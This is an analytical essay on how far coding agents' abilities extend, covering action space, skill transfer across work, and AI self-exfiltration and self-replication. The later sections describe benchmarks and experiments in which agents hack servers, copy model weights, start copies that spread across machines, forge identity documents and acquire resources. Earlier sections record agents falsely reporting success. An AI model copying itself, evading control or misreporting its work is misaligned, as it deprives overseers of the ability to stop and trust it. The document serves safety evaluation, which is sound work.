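A computer-use agent can do roughly what the applications on the machine let their user do, even though its list of actions is fixed. Anthropic's list has 17 actions, far fewer than the 83 tools that were insufficient for so many ServiceNow tasks, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. A click can make text bold in one application and pay an invoice in another. If the machine has a terminal, the agent can type commands, and if it has a browser, the agent can use every website where the user has logged in.

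The range of things a computer-use agent can do comes from the applications and accounts it can reach, rather than from its ability to control a mouse. People also use a touchscreen to operate a ticket machine at a railway station, but they can't do much with it except buy tickets.

OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, shows how the two routes overlap. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed each task and found that about a third involve more than one application. About 15% need only a terminal, and in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. Some models installed programming packages even though their harness had no tool for running code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did this to collect contact details from several documents into a spreadsheet. Epoch AI didn't count how often this happened, but it's hard to give an agent an ordinary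 desktop without also giving it a way to run programs.

Running code and operating a browser don't give an agent exactly the same abilities. In the experiments by Bechard and colleagues, some tasks required an administrator to act as another user. The shell agents sent what looked like the right request and received a reply that indicated success, but nothing changed, because the platform tracks this setting through the browser. The browser agents needed two clicks. Some ServiceNow workflows also have to be built in a drag-and-drop editor because the platform has no public interface for creating them with a program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shell agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the shell agent failed. Some of this difference is luck, since an agent doesn't succeed at the same tasks on every run. Current products increasingly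 include both methods, so each can make up for gaps in the other.

### Computing is different from access

Python is Turing complete, which means that, given enough time and memory, it can compute anything that any computer can. An agent that can run Python can therefore run any program, but this doesn't show that it can take any action. Turing completeness concerns functions, which turn an input into an output, and not what the computer is connected to.

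If a program runs on a machine in a locked room, with no network connection or stored passwords, and nobody reads the screen or takes anything out of the room, its action space is the machine itself. It can compute any computable function, and with enough memory it could simulate an entire bank, but it can't change a balance at a real bank, send an email or ask anyone a question. It can generate every possible password for another system, but it has nowhere to try them.

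A system can also have dangerous powers without being Turing complete. If the bank removed all the checks from its transfer function, the function would still take only two account numbers and an amount. It could compute very little, but whoever controlled it could empty every account in the bank.

Turing completeness is not enough to give an agent a wide action space, and an action space can be harmful without it. An interpreter lets an agent combine requests in ways nobody planned, but this matters only if some system accepts those requests. Coding agents have a wide action space because developers usually run them on machines with a network connection, files and stored credentials.

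### What code can't do by itself

Even an agent with broad computer access cannot reach some things directly. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats code as the general medium through which agents act, but notes that physical state and human intent "are not themselves code". A program can measure or influence them only through a sensor, a machine or a person.

Physical action is the most obvious limit. An agent can't carry a box across a room unless it controls a machine that can. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), another survey, covers research in which language models write programs that control robots, so the limit depends on which machines the agent is connected to. Without a suitable machine, the agent needs people. If there is money to pay them, it can get around much of the limit by ordering a delivery or hiring a technician.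 But this is slower than running a program, and people may ask questions or refuse.

However well an agent programs, it can't get a secret that is in somebody's head or on a machine it can't reach unless a person or system reveals it. Buying services rarely helps, but persuasion can, because people do give their passwords to callers who sound convincing.

Money does less to overcome computational difficulty than any other limit. Modern encryption commonly uses 128-bit keys, of which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a trillion keys per second would need on average about five billion billion years to find the right one. Renting a million such computers would reduce this to about five trillion years, still several hundred times the age of the universe. In practice, an agent would have to look for a copy of the key, a mistake in the software or a person who could unlock the data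 for it.

A bank's identity check may require things a program doesn't have, such as a passport, a live face on a video call or a customer at the counter. Software can imitate some of this evidence, but how well that works depends on how carefully the bank checks. An agent can get past the check more reliably if a real person opens the account for it, either for pay or because they were deceived.

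Money limits what an agent can do, because most services require payment in advance and someone has to hold the account. An agent with a user's card details can spend the user's money, although some products add a check. OpenAI's dots, for example, ask the user to confirm each purchase. An agent could also earn money by selling work, but it would need an account to receive payment. Access to money eases several of the other limits, especially those on physical action and ordinary computing power.

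Human approval can be a firm limit if it goes through a channel that the agent can't operate. For example, a payment that needs a manager's signature on paper can't go ahead until the manager signs. But if the manager approves payments with a button on a computer that the agent controls, the agent may be able to press it. A manager may also approve a request because its description is misleading, or because they have stopped reading after dozens of requests that day.

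Apart from computational difficulty, all these limits depend on people and institutions that can refuse, so they aren't entirely specific to coding agents. Even a chatbot with no tools can try to persuade the person it's talking to. An agent with a network connection and an email account can also choose whom to approach, write to thousands of people and pay those who agree to help. Today's agents may or may not have the skill to do this well.

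### Code that other people run

The program in the locked room didn't affect the outside world because nobody took anything out. Now suppose a colleague copies code it has written onto a memory stick and runs it at her own desk. That code can use her files, network connection and accounts, even though the machine in the room is still isolated.

Computer security research distinguishes a program's permissions, which are what it may do directly, from its authority, which also includes the effects it can bring about through others. An agent that may only edit files in one folder has few permissions, but if a company's servers automatically run those files for customers, the agent's authority extends to everything those servers can do.

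A coding agent that only proposes changes to a program, without a shell or a network connection, still acts on the world whenever someone accepts a change and runs the result. This is routine, since a coding agent's main purpose is to produce code for others to run. How far the agent can act depends on how carefully people review its work and on what the finished program has access to.

A coding agent limited to a few fixed operations, such as editing named files and running approved tests, can still run arbitrary code, because a test runs the code it checks and the agent wrote that code. This makes the premise harder to refute than it first appeared, since such an agent was the obvious counterexample. The agent is bounded by the machine that runs the tests and whatever that machine can reach.

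## Does skill at software work carry over to other work?

An agent with a shell and a company's passwords can send any request that the company's systems accept, but it still has to know which requests would accomplish its task. The second premise of the case against boundedness is that the skill needed for software work is also useful for many other tasks. Drexler, by contrast, expected a system built for one kind of work to lack the abilities needed for very different kinds.

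People already use coding agents for tax returns and holiday plans, so the agents can evidently do some work beyond software. The source of this wider ability determines whether a developer could remove it.

### Three explanations of breadth

There are three main explanations, and all of them could be partly true:

- Shared base: a "coding" model is a general model with extra training. It learned about tax law from ordinary text before it practised programming, and the practice left that knowledge in place.
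- Transfer: training on code improves other abilities. A model that has practised programming may have learned to divide a long job into steps and check the result, which also helps with a tax return.
- Recasting: an agent can turn other tasks into programs. If it would make mistakes adding up 10,000 invoices itself, it can write a short script that adds them correctly. The bookkeeping task has become a software task.

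If the breadth comes only from a shared base, a company could build a narrower coding model by starting from a narrower base, though its quality might suffer. If coding skill also carries over to other work, that plan would partly fail, because coding practice would restore some of the breadth. If agents do other work mainly by recasting it as programming, their competence ends where a program can't get the information it needs or can't tell a good result from a bad one.

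To isolate transfer, researchers have to train a model only on software, then test it on other work against a copy without that training. To isolate recasting, they have to give one model the same task with and without the ability to run programs. Most published comparisons change several things at once.

### A coding model and its general sibling

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it published test results for the new model, its previous coding model and its previous general model. One test, GDPval, measures how often a model's work ties with or beats a professional's on well-specified office tasks from 44 occupations.

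| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office work | 70.9% | Not reported | 70.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop tasks | 64.7% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 56.8% | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 77.3% | 64.0% | 62.2% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 81.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
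| Capture-the-flag challenges | Security exercises | 77.6% | 67.4% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2 on GDPval, a test of office work. On desktop tasks, it scored 26.5 points higher than the previous coding model and came fairly close to people, who score about 72%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and for GDPval the model had custom skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work.

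The figures can't show that practice at coding improved anything else, because the new model, according to OpenAI, combines the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. The gain on desktop tasks may simply come from more practice at using a screen.

The two older models, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2, are more informative. They scored within two points of each other on all five tests that have figures for both. The model labelled for coding performed about the same as the other, even at programming, as we would expect if both share a base.

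Drexler's claim about absent abilities may still be true of a system that has learned only programming, but OpenAI's coding agent doesn't run on such a system.

### Practice in one field, tests in another

Some direct evidence of transfer comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues, who added code to the training text and found that scores on reasoning problems in ordinary language improved by up to 8.2%. This is a relative gain, so a score of 50% would rise to about 54% at most. Solving reasoning problems is also very different from keeping a company's accounts.

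After pre-training, coding agents practise on software tasks through reinforcement learning. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model, on 1,700 such tasks. The model earned credit for the share of checks of the requested work that it passed, but on tasks that changed existing software, it earned nothing if it broke a working feature. It couldn't see these checks, so it had to decide for itself what to test.

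The trained model improved on all six coding benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, and on a set of 20 projects that ask for complete software systems, it finished five, up from one. Before training, its typical failed attempt on one benchmark still passed 86% of the target tests. After training, it more often carried out the whole specification and based its tests on the requirements instead of on its own code. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than facts about software.

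A habit like that should help with office work too, but they tested only coding. Their closest test to other work was Terminal-Bench 3, which includes command-line tasks in science, hardware and media. The score on that benchmark rose from 1.4% to 12.1%.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to software. They trained a general open model on 363 office tasks, such as comparing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which ones to renew. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. When it tried to repair software, it reread the same material less often and made shorter changes that were closer to the reference solutions. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled.

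This is some of the best evidence that office work and software work draw on the same habits, but it has weaknesses. Ritchie and colleagues, like Mehta and colleagues, work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and they describe their explanation of why the training helped as a hypothesis. The training may also have been closer to programming than it sounds, because a companion study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), lists terminals among the tools in this set of tasks. And training on coding might not improve office work as much as training on office work improved coding.

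*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* also notes that most open research trains a model in a single field, usually code or mathematics, and reports gains in that same field. This helps explain why there is so little evidence on transfer from coding to other fields, the direction that matters most here.

### The same model with different tools

An agent can also be narrow because its harness keeps the model from using abilities it already has. OpenHands is a coding agent with a shell, a text editor and a browser that shows the model only text. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) added a browser that provides screenshots, a search engine and a viewer for files such as PDFs and spreadsheets. They tested the resulting agent, OpenHands-Versa, without adapting it to each benchmark.

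With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model in both agents, the added tools raised the score on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, from 37.2% to 51.2%. On The Agent Company, which simulates jobs at a software company, the score rose from 26.3% to 30.9%. On SWE-Bench Multimodal, which consists of bugs in software for web pages and other visual interfaces, the score hardly changed (31.7% without the tools and 31.3% with them). A few general tools made the coding agent much better at research and barely affected its programming. Since both agents used the same model, the model must already have had the ability, which supports the shared-base explanation.

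Soni and colleagues put more emphasis on a different comparison, in which OpenHands-Versa, running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4, beat the best published specialist agents by 9.1 points on SWE-Bench Multimodal, 1.3 on GAIA and 9.1 on The Agent Company. In the 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that specialist agents provide no practical benefit in these domains. That's too strong, because the specialists ran on other models, many of them older, so some of the lead probably comes from the model. OpenHands-Versa also failed two thirds of the jobs at the simulated company.

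Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested the reverse in *Programming with Pixels* by having computer-use agents do software work in a standard code editor. They sampled 300 tasks of 15 kinds, including repairing programs, copying a web design and changing the editor's settings. With only the screen, mouse and keyboard, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 22.3%. When it could also edit files directly and use a shell, it averaged 50.7%. A specialist coding harness running the same model scored 48.8%.

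On one set of short programming exercises, the agents scored 25% through the screen and 100% with direct access to files. They knew how to write the programs, but working through a screen limited them because they couldn't reliably get the code into the editor. They typed into the wrong box, or described things that weren't on the screen. This limit was already shrinking with the 2025 models in the experiment, since the best screen-only score had roughly doubled in seven months. The agents also had at most 20 steps for each task.

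### Turning a robot's job into a program

Recasting a task as programming has its clearest support in robotics. A robot that has to put blocks on a shelf must choose which block to move first and how to move its arm, and each choice restricts the others. In earlier studies, language models did poorly at making these geometric decisions directly, even when the prompt included the geometry. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had coding agents write a program that makes the decisions.

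Merler and colleagues used 28 simulated environments. In each, an agent got a description of the task, access to the simulator and $20 worth of model use, and could run any experiments it liked before submitting a program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new arrangements of the objects, with no language model involved.

For 16 of the environments, there was already planning software that relies on hand-written rules and skills, and it succeeded 47% of the time. The programs from Codex succeeded 95% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 56% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while those from Claude Code with Opus 5 succeeded 82%.

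One agent built a mathematical model of a commercial robot arm from what it already knew about the arm. It had the simulated arm hold a block in different positions and compared the block's actual location with the model's prediction. By adjusting six numbers, it reduced the typical error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. Much of this is ordinary engineering, and the agent could do it because it could run its own experiments.

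Merler and colleagues also tested Opus 5 without that ability. It could write a program and read the simulator's source code, but a fixed procedure ran the program and returned a few kinds of error message. Across all 28 environments, this version succeeded 28% of the time, against 84% for an Opus 5 agent that had the source code and could run code itself. The researchers also switched off extended thinking in the weaker version, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of the stronger agent's success depended on writing and testing programs.

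Controlling a real robot is harder because it has to estimate the position of every object from its cameras, while these programs received the exact positions. The agents also did badly in several environments that involved sweeping or pouring many small objects. But they had no special training for this study, and the tasks were very different from fixing a website.

### Longer work on a screen

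A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a browser. A model with a 100-minute horizon on software tasks would therefore have a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes on computer-use tasks.

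This is evidence against a strong version of the premise, because models that were good at software were poor at work that most people would find easier. The estimate is rough, because the desktop benchmark, OSWorld, reported only overall scores, and METR had to assume that success falls with task length as it does in its own software tests. The OSWorld paper attributed about 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, and such failures are weak evidence about general ability. METR also found that computer use was roughly two years behind software work but improving about as fast.

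On short tasks, the models have since caught up with people. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, above the human score of about 72%. But those tasks take a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the company's guide, finds the receipts in an email account, matches them with bank records and looks up an employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it's supposed to ask the user before submitting anything.

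Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, but its partial score was 54.8%. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, based on about 27 checks on average, and the partial score is the average of these task scores. The binary score counts only tasks with a full score of 1, so an agent that scored 0.9 on every task would have a partial score of 90% and a binary score of 0%. The binary score is more relevant to someone who wants the expenses claim done, but the partial score is a better guide to how much an agent can change along the way, because a failed attempt can still send the employer a claim for the wrong amount.

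Scores from different studies may also cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that improve through exploration, uses only an offline subset of 82 tasks, so we can't compare its totals directly with totals for all 108.

Performance fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in this comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user and didn't check their results. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes few of the failures to clicking or coding.

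Recasting helped, but it had limits. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, file operations and direct requests to other programs. It did well when an application had a structured interface for programs, and less well when a requirement appeared only on screen during the task. With one run per model, these results describe how GPT-5.5 worked but don't test the method. They are consistent with the idea that recasting fails when the program doesn't receive the relevant information.

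In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it keeps up to date, METR still says that time horizons probably range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also warns that its tests mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### Running a company's business software

Managing a company's orders, stock and staff records takes more judgement than most benchmark tasks, even when an agent can reach all of them through a shell. Ivanov and colleagues set up a fictional company in Odoo, where one task was to supply 40 office chairs to one customer within seven days and 30 to another within ten. Each customer had a budget. The agent had to divide the stock, arrange to make more chairs, keep costs low and maintain a profit margin of at least 25%.

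Ivanov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. A separate program compared the final database with the correct result to check whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked the records properly and followed company policy.

In a first trial of ten easy scenarios, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. It created orders for one or two customers, picked the cheapest supplier and issued invoices, although it had no tools made for Odoo and very little documentation. The agent had serious trouble only after Ivanov and colleagues raised the difficulty to at least five decisions and five constraints. At that level, many of the problems were also hard for people to solve without a computer.

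At medium difficulty, the agent's solutions usually worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest scenarios, it stopped meeting the constraints. GPT-5's plans were often as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes when sending requests to Odoo, and it scored lower. So business judgement and technical skill didn't always go together in this small experiment.

The failures were of four kinds:

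- The agent used crude shortcuts, such as picking out American vendors by their names. It had understood the policy, but the program it wrote didn't carry it out.
- It invented facts. Asked to scrap circuit boards with water damage, it decided that they must be in a fridge. It searched for a fridge that didn't exist, found no boards there and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.
- It ignored rules. It split up an employee's holiday although the policy required consecutive days off.
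- It was overconfident. It almost always reported success, whatever the result.

Turning a business task into a program is useful only if the program represents the business correctly. In the first two cases, the agent's programs ran without an error but modelled the business incorrectly.

The test had only twenty scenarios, and both models date from 2025. Bechard and colleagues gave newer models a shell, and these models completed most of their business tasks. But those tasks were different, so the result doesn't show that newer models would avoid the four failures. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* were also newer, and they still lost track of constraints and guessed at missing information. Newer models seem able to do much more of the routine work, but long jobs with many conditions remain difficult.

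### Is coding unusual because errors show up at once?

Success at programming may be a poor guide to success elsewhere. *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, an essay on agent design, argues that programming suits AI agents unusually well. A program runs or fails within seconds, and tests give a clear result. The internet has plenty of code and explanations of how programmers work. The people who build the models are programmers themselves, so they notice the agents' weaknesses and have a strong reason to fix them. In most other professions, much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, and results can be slow to appear. A lawyer, for example, may not learn for years whether her advice was good.

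Ivanov and colleagues attribute their agent's overconfidence to this difference, since Odoo flagged technical errors but not bad decisions. They suspect that training on code teaches agents to consider a program successful if it runs. If so, practice at coding could make an agent worse at judging its other work, the opposite of the helpful transfer Mehta and colleagues hope for. Ivanov and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though it fits what their agent did.

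*Mind the Gap* (2026), which tested coding agents on an exam in office software, found a similar pattern with newer models. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%, against a reference score of 95.5%. The agents' programs ran successfully 98% to 99% of the time, but the agents lost marks on details such as the exact name of a style, the colour of an object or the layout of a chart, where a mistake produces no error message.

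Yet agents can sometimes create the feedback they need. In the robot environments, the simulator showed the agents the state of every object but rewarded them only for reaching the goal. The agents wrote their own tests, collected awkward arrangements of the objects and tried their programs on them. Training can encourage this, as Mehta and colleagues found when they hid the checks from their model. Ritchie and colleagues' office training also made their model check its work more often, in both office tasks and software.

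This works less well when the agent has misunderstood the goal. In one environment, agents running GPT-6 Astra had to sort cubes into bins and worked out a rule from the simulator's responses. Their rule was correct for four cubes but failed every time there were twenty. When the agents could read the simulator's source code, which stated the right bin for each cube, their success rate rose from 43% to 95%. Agents face a similar problem with a company's unwritten policies, which they can't look up in source code.

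The benchmarks probably understate the importance of feedback. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. GDPval covers 44 occupations, but its tasks are well specified, so they mostly leave out deciding what needs doing, which is a large part of many jobs.

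The objection is therefore a convincing warning about quality, but it gives much less support to the idea that a coding agent is bounded, because an agent can act in a field without being good at it. The agent that chose the wrong vendors could still place the orders. Drexler's translation system can't guide a vehicle at all, whereas a coding agent will usually attempt an unfamiliar job and may report that it went well.

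The tasks that worry people most also differ in how quickly they give feedback. An agent that tries to start a program on another machine soon learns whether the program is running. If it has to earn the money to keep that machine, it must find customers, set prices and judge what people will pay for, and it may not learn for months that it chose badly.

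## Could a coding agent copy itself elsewhere or acquire resources?

An agent that has to earn the money for its own server has already left its developer's control and found another machine to run on. People tend to call all of this "escape", but it involves three things that can happen separately:

- Self-exfiltration is an AI system copying its own weights out of its developer's control. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.
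- Self-replication is an AI system setting up a working copy of itself on another machine.
- Resource acquisition is an AI system obtaining computing power, money, accounts or access beyond what it received for its task.

An agent can exfiltrate itself without replicating, for example by copying its weights to a storage account where nothing runs them. It can also acquire resources without copying itself, such as by mining cryptocurrency on its user's servers.

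The coding agent that repaired the delivery dates couldn't have copied its weights from the developer's laptop, because they were on its maker's servers. But it could have copied its harness and instructions to another machine, and that copy would work as long as it had a key for paid access to the model. An Alignment Forum post, *personality self replicators*, points out that this is far easier than moving weights. About 50 kilobytes of text files define an agent built on OpenClaw, a framework for long-running agents. The model's maker can stop such copies by closing the account that pays for them, but that wouldn't stop a copy running its own weights on somebody else's hardware.

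### What copying requires

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into four abilities. An agent has to obtain its own weights, deploy itself on new machines, get the money or computing power to run there, and keep the copy running outside human control.

Some of this work is ordinary system administration. Engineers routinely copy large files between machines, install the software that runs a model, start it as a service and set it to restart after a crash. A company might well give any of these jobs to a coding agent. Renting a server mostly involves filling in web forms, if the agent has an account and a way to pay.

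Each ability also has a harder version. An AI company guards its weights, so an agent without permission to copy them has to defeat security measures. If it can't pay for a machine, it has to break into one or persuade somebody else to pay. A bank or cloud provider may ask for an identity document. To keep running, a copy must either pay its bills or go unnoticed on hardware whose owner would switch it off. Skill at software is enough for the ordinary versions and helps with the break-ins, but fooling an identity check or earning a steady income takes other skills.

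### What RepliBench measured

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. The Institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. In one family, the agent signs up for a cloud account and passes the email and text-message verification. In another, it copies a model's weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. The agent may also have to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie, or set up copies of itself across a network and check whether each copy can do the same. The Institute ran everything in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

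It tested seven models, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families and on the hardest variants of 9. These scores are the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time reaches 50% on this measure. The measure suits a safety test because an agent that can keep trying needs to succeed only once, though in the real world a failed attempt might alert somebody.

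The models did well where a website or program had a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' sites, choose suitable machines and make cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check. Many tried to draw the card with a simple graphics program, and the Institute expected newer image generators to help with this. The models also struggled with realistic defences around the weights and with setting up a copy that would keep running reliably. Setting up such a copy is a software job, so being good at programming didn't guarantee success even at the tasks closest to it.

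Some models reported success without having done anything. Others identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, so their scores may understate their abilities. The Institute uses the results mainly to identify models that probably can't replicate because they can't do all the component tasks. A model that can do each task might still fail to do them in sequence.

Scores had risen by the end of 2025. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compared models on 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. The Institute still judged real-world success unlikely, because its tasks were simplified and a real agent would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would get through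 all four only 13% of the time, though it could improve its odds by retrying. The models remained weakest at the later stages, deploying copies and keeping them running.

### From a break-in to a working copy

RepliBench tested the parts separately. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each agent to break into a particular server, copy a model and its harness there and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

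The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they tried to copy those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the attempts in which it didn't refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its success rate over all attempts was 15%. The Qwen models tried to copy their own weights. Excluding refusals, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 19% of its attempts, and the newer Qwen3.6-27B, less than a quarter of the size, in 33%.

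The results for three releases of Claude Opus show where the improvement came from.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights there | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

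Opus 4 broke in every time but then usually failed to move a large file and get a model running. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 did both nearly every time. The break-ins were too easy to show any progress, so nearly all of the gain was in the ordinary system administration that coding agents practise. This supports the premise that skill at software carries over.

Air and colleagues also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy broke into a server in Finland, and the next one into a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it after the copy in India.

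Air and colleagues had made the task easy, however. Each server had one deliberate weakness, no defences and a stored password of a kind that real web applications rarely expose. The servers also had the right hardware for running the model, and the agent knew where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty would probably be finding suitable, vulnerable servers on the open internet, which they didn't test. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environment to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

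Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. Both sides may be right about different networks. A transfer of that size would stand out in an ordinary office, but few machines there could run the model.

AI companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that call for extra protection. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

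### Moving a trillion parameters

If an agent got access to the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, it would have to copy 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. That would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9 days at 10 megabits per second.

The agent also needs hardware to run the copy. Models run on accelerators, which are chips made for this kind of calculation, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. The agent would need at least thirteen of these to hold the 1,000 gigabytes of weights, and more to do useful work, because the model also uses memory for the text it is processing.

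The same arithmetic gives very different results for smaller things an agent might copy.

| What the agent copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit/s | Time at 10 megabits/s | 80-gigabyte accelerators to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 2 |
| Model with 27 billion parameters | 27 gigabytes | 4 minutes | 6 hours | 1 |
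| An agent's instructions and notes | 50 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 0.04 seconds | None |

On a fast connection, the transfer is a minor obstacle even for the largest model. Hardware is a bigger obstacle because the agent needs it for as long as it runs. Air and colleagues put the rent for two suitable accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, the thirteen that the largest model needs would cost roughly $780 to $1,250 a day, whereas the single accelerator that a 27-billion-parameter model needs costs $24 to $48. The larger model would have to earn or steal about thirty times as much to keep running.

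Some experts think the largest models can't copy themselves for now. One of them, Watkins, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate because it needs too many resources. That is reasonable for a model spreading from one hacked machine to the next, but less convincing for a single copy in a large data centre, where thirteen accelerators are a small part of what is available.

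### Weights that nobody has to steal

With an open-weight model, the first of the four abilities is trivial, because anyone can download the weights without defeating any security. The developer also can't withdraw or retrain a downloaded copy. In some of the Palisade experiments, the agent, most often Opus 4.6, worked out that the Qwen weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. Downloading the weights also avoids the suspicious transfer out of a company's network that O'Reilly described, although the new machine still has to receive the file.

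An agent that runs on a closed model can therefore leave behind a working agent without stealing anything. Whether this counts as self-replication depends partly on how the term is defined. The copy isn't Claude, and it is only as capable as the model it runs on, but it can keep following the same instructions, and the original's developer can't shut it down. To spread further, the copied model must be able to do the next break-in and installation itself. Qwen3.6-27B did this on easy targets.

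People can also build such systems on purpose. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions built an experimental computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Earlier worms relied on particular weaknesses, so repairing these stopped them. The new worm runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over, and the models work out a different attack for each new target. Once a person starts the worm, it can spread even if the models have no tendency to escape on their own.

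In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of how little hardware a model could run on. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token program would take about 43 minutes to write. In a separate test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other.

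This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report, notes that GLM-5.2 achieved this on imitation devices that anyone could log in to without a password, and that Anthropic hasn't shown a model spreading among real household devices. Like Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 was also spreading a different model, not itself. Smaller models managed parts of the process but, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, had trouble completing all of it. Anthropic predicted that they would manage this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

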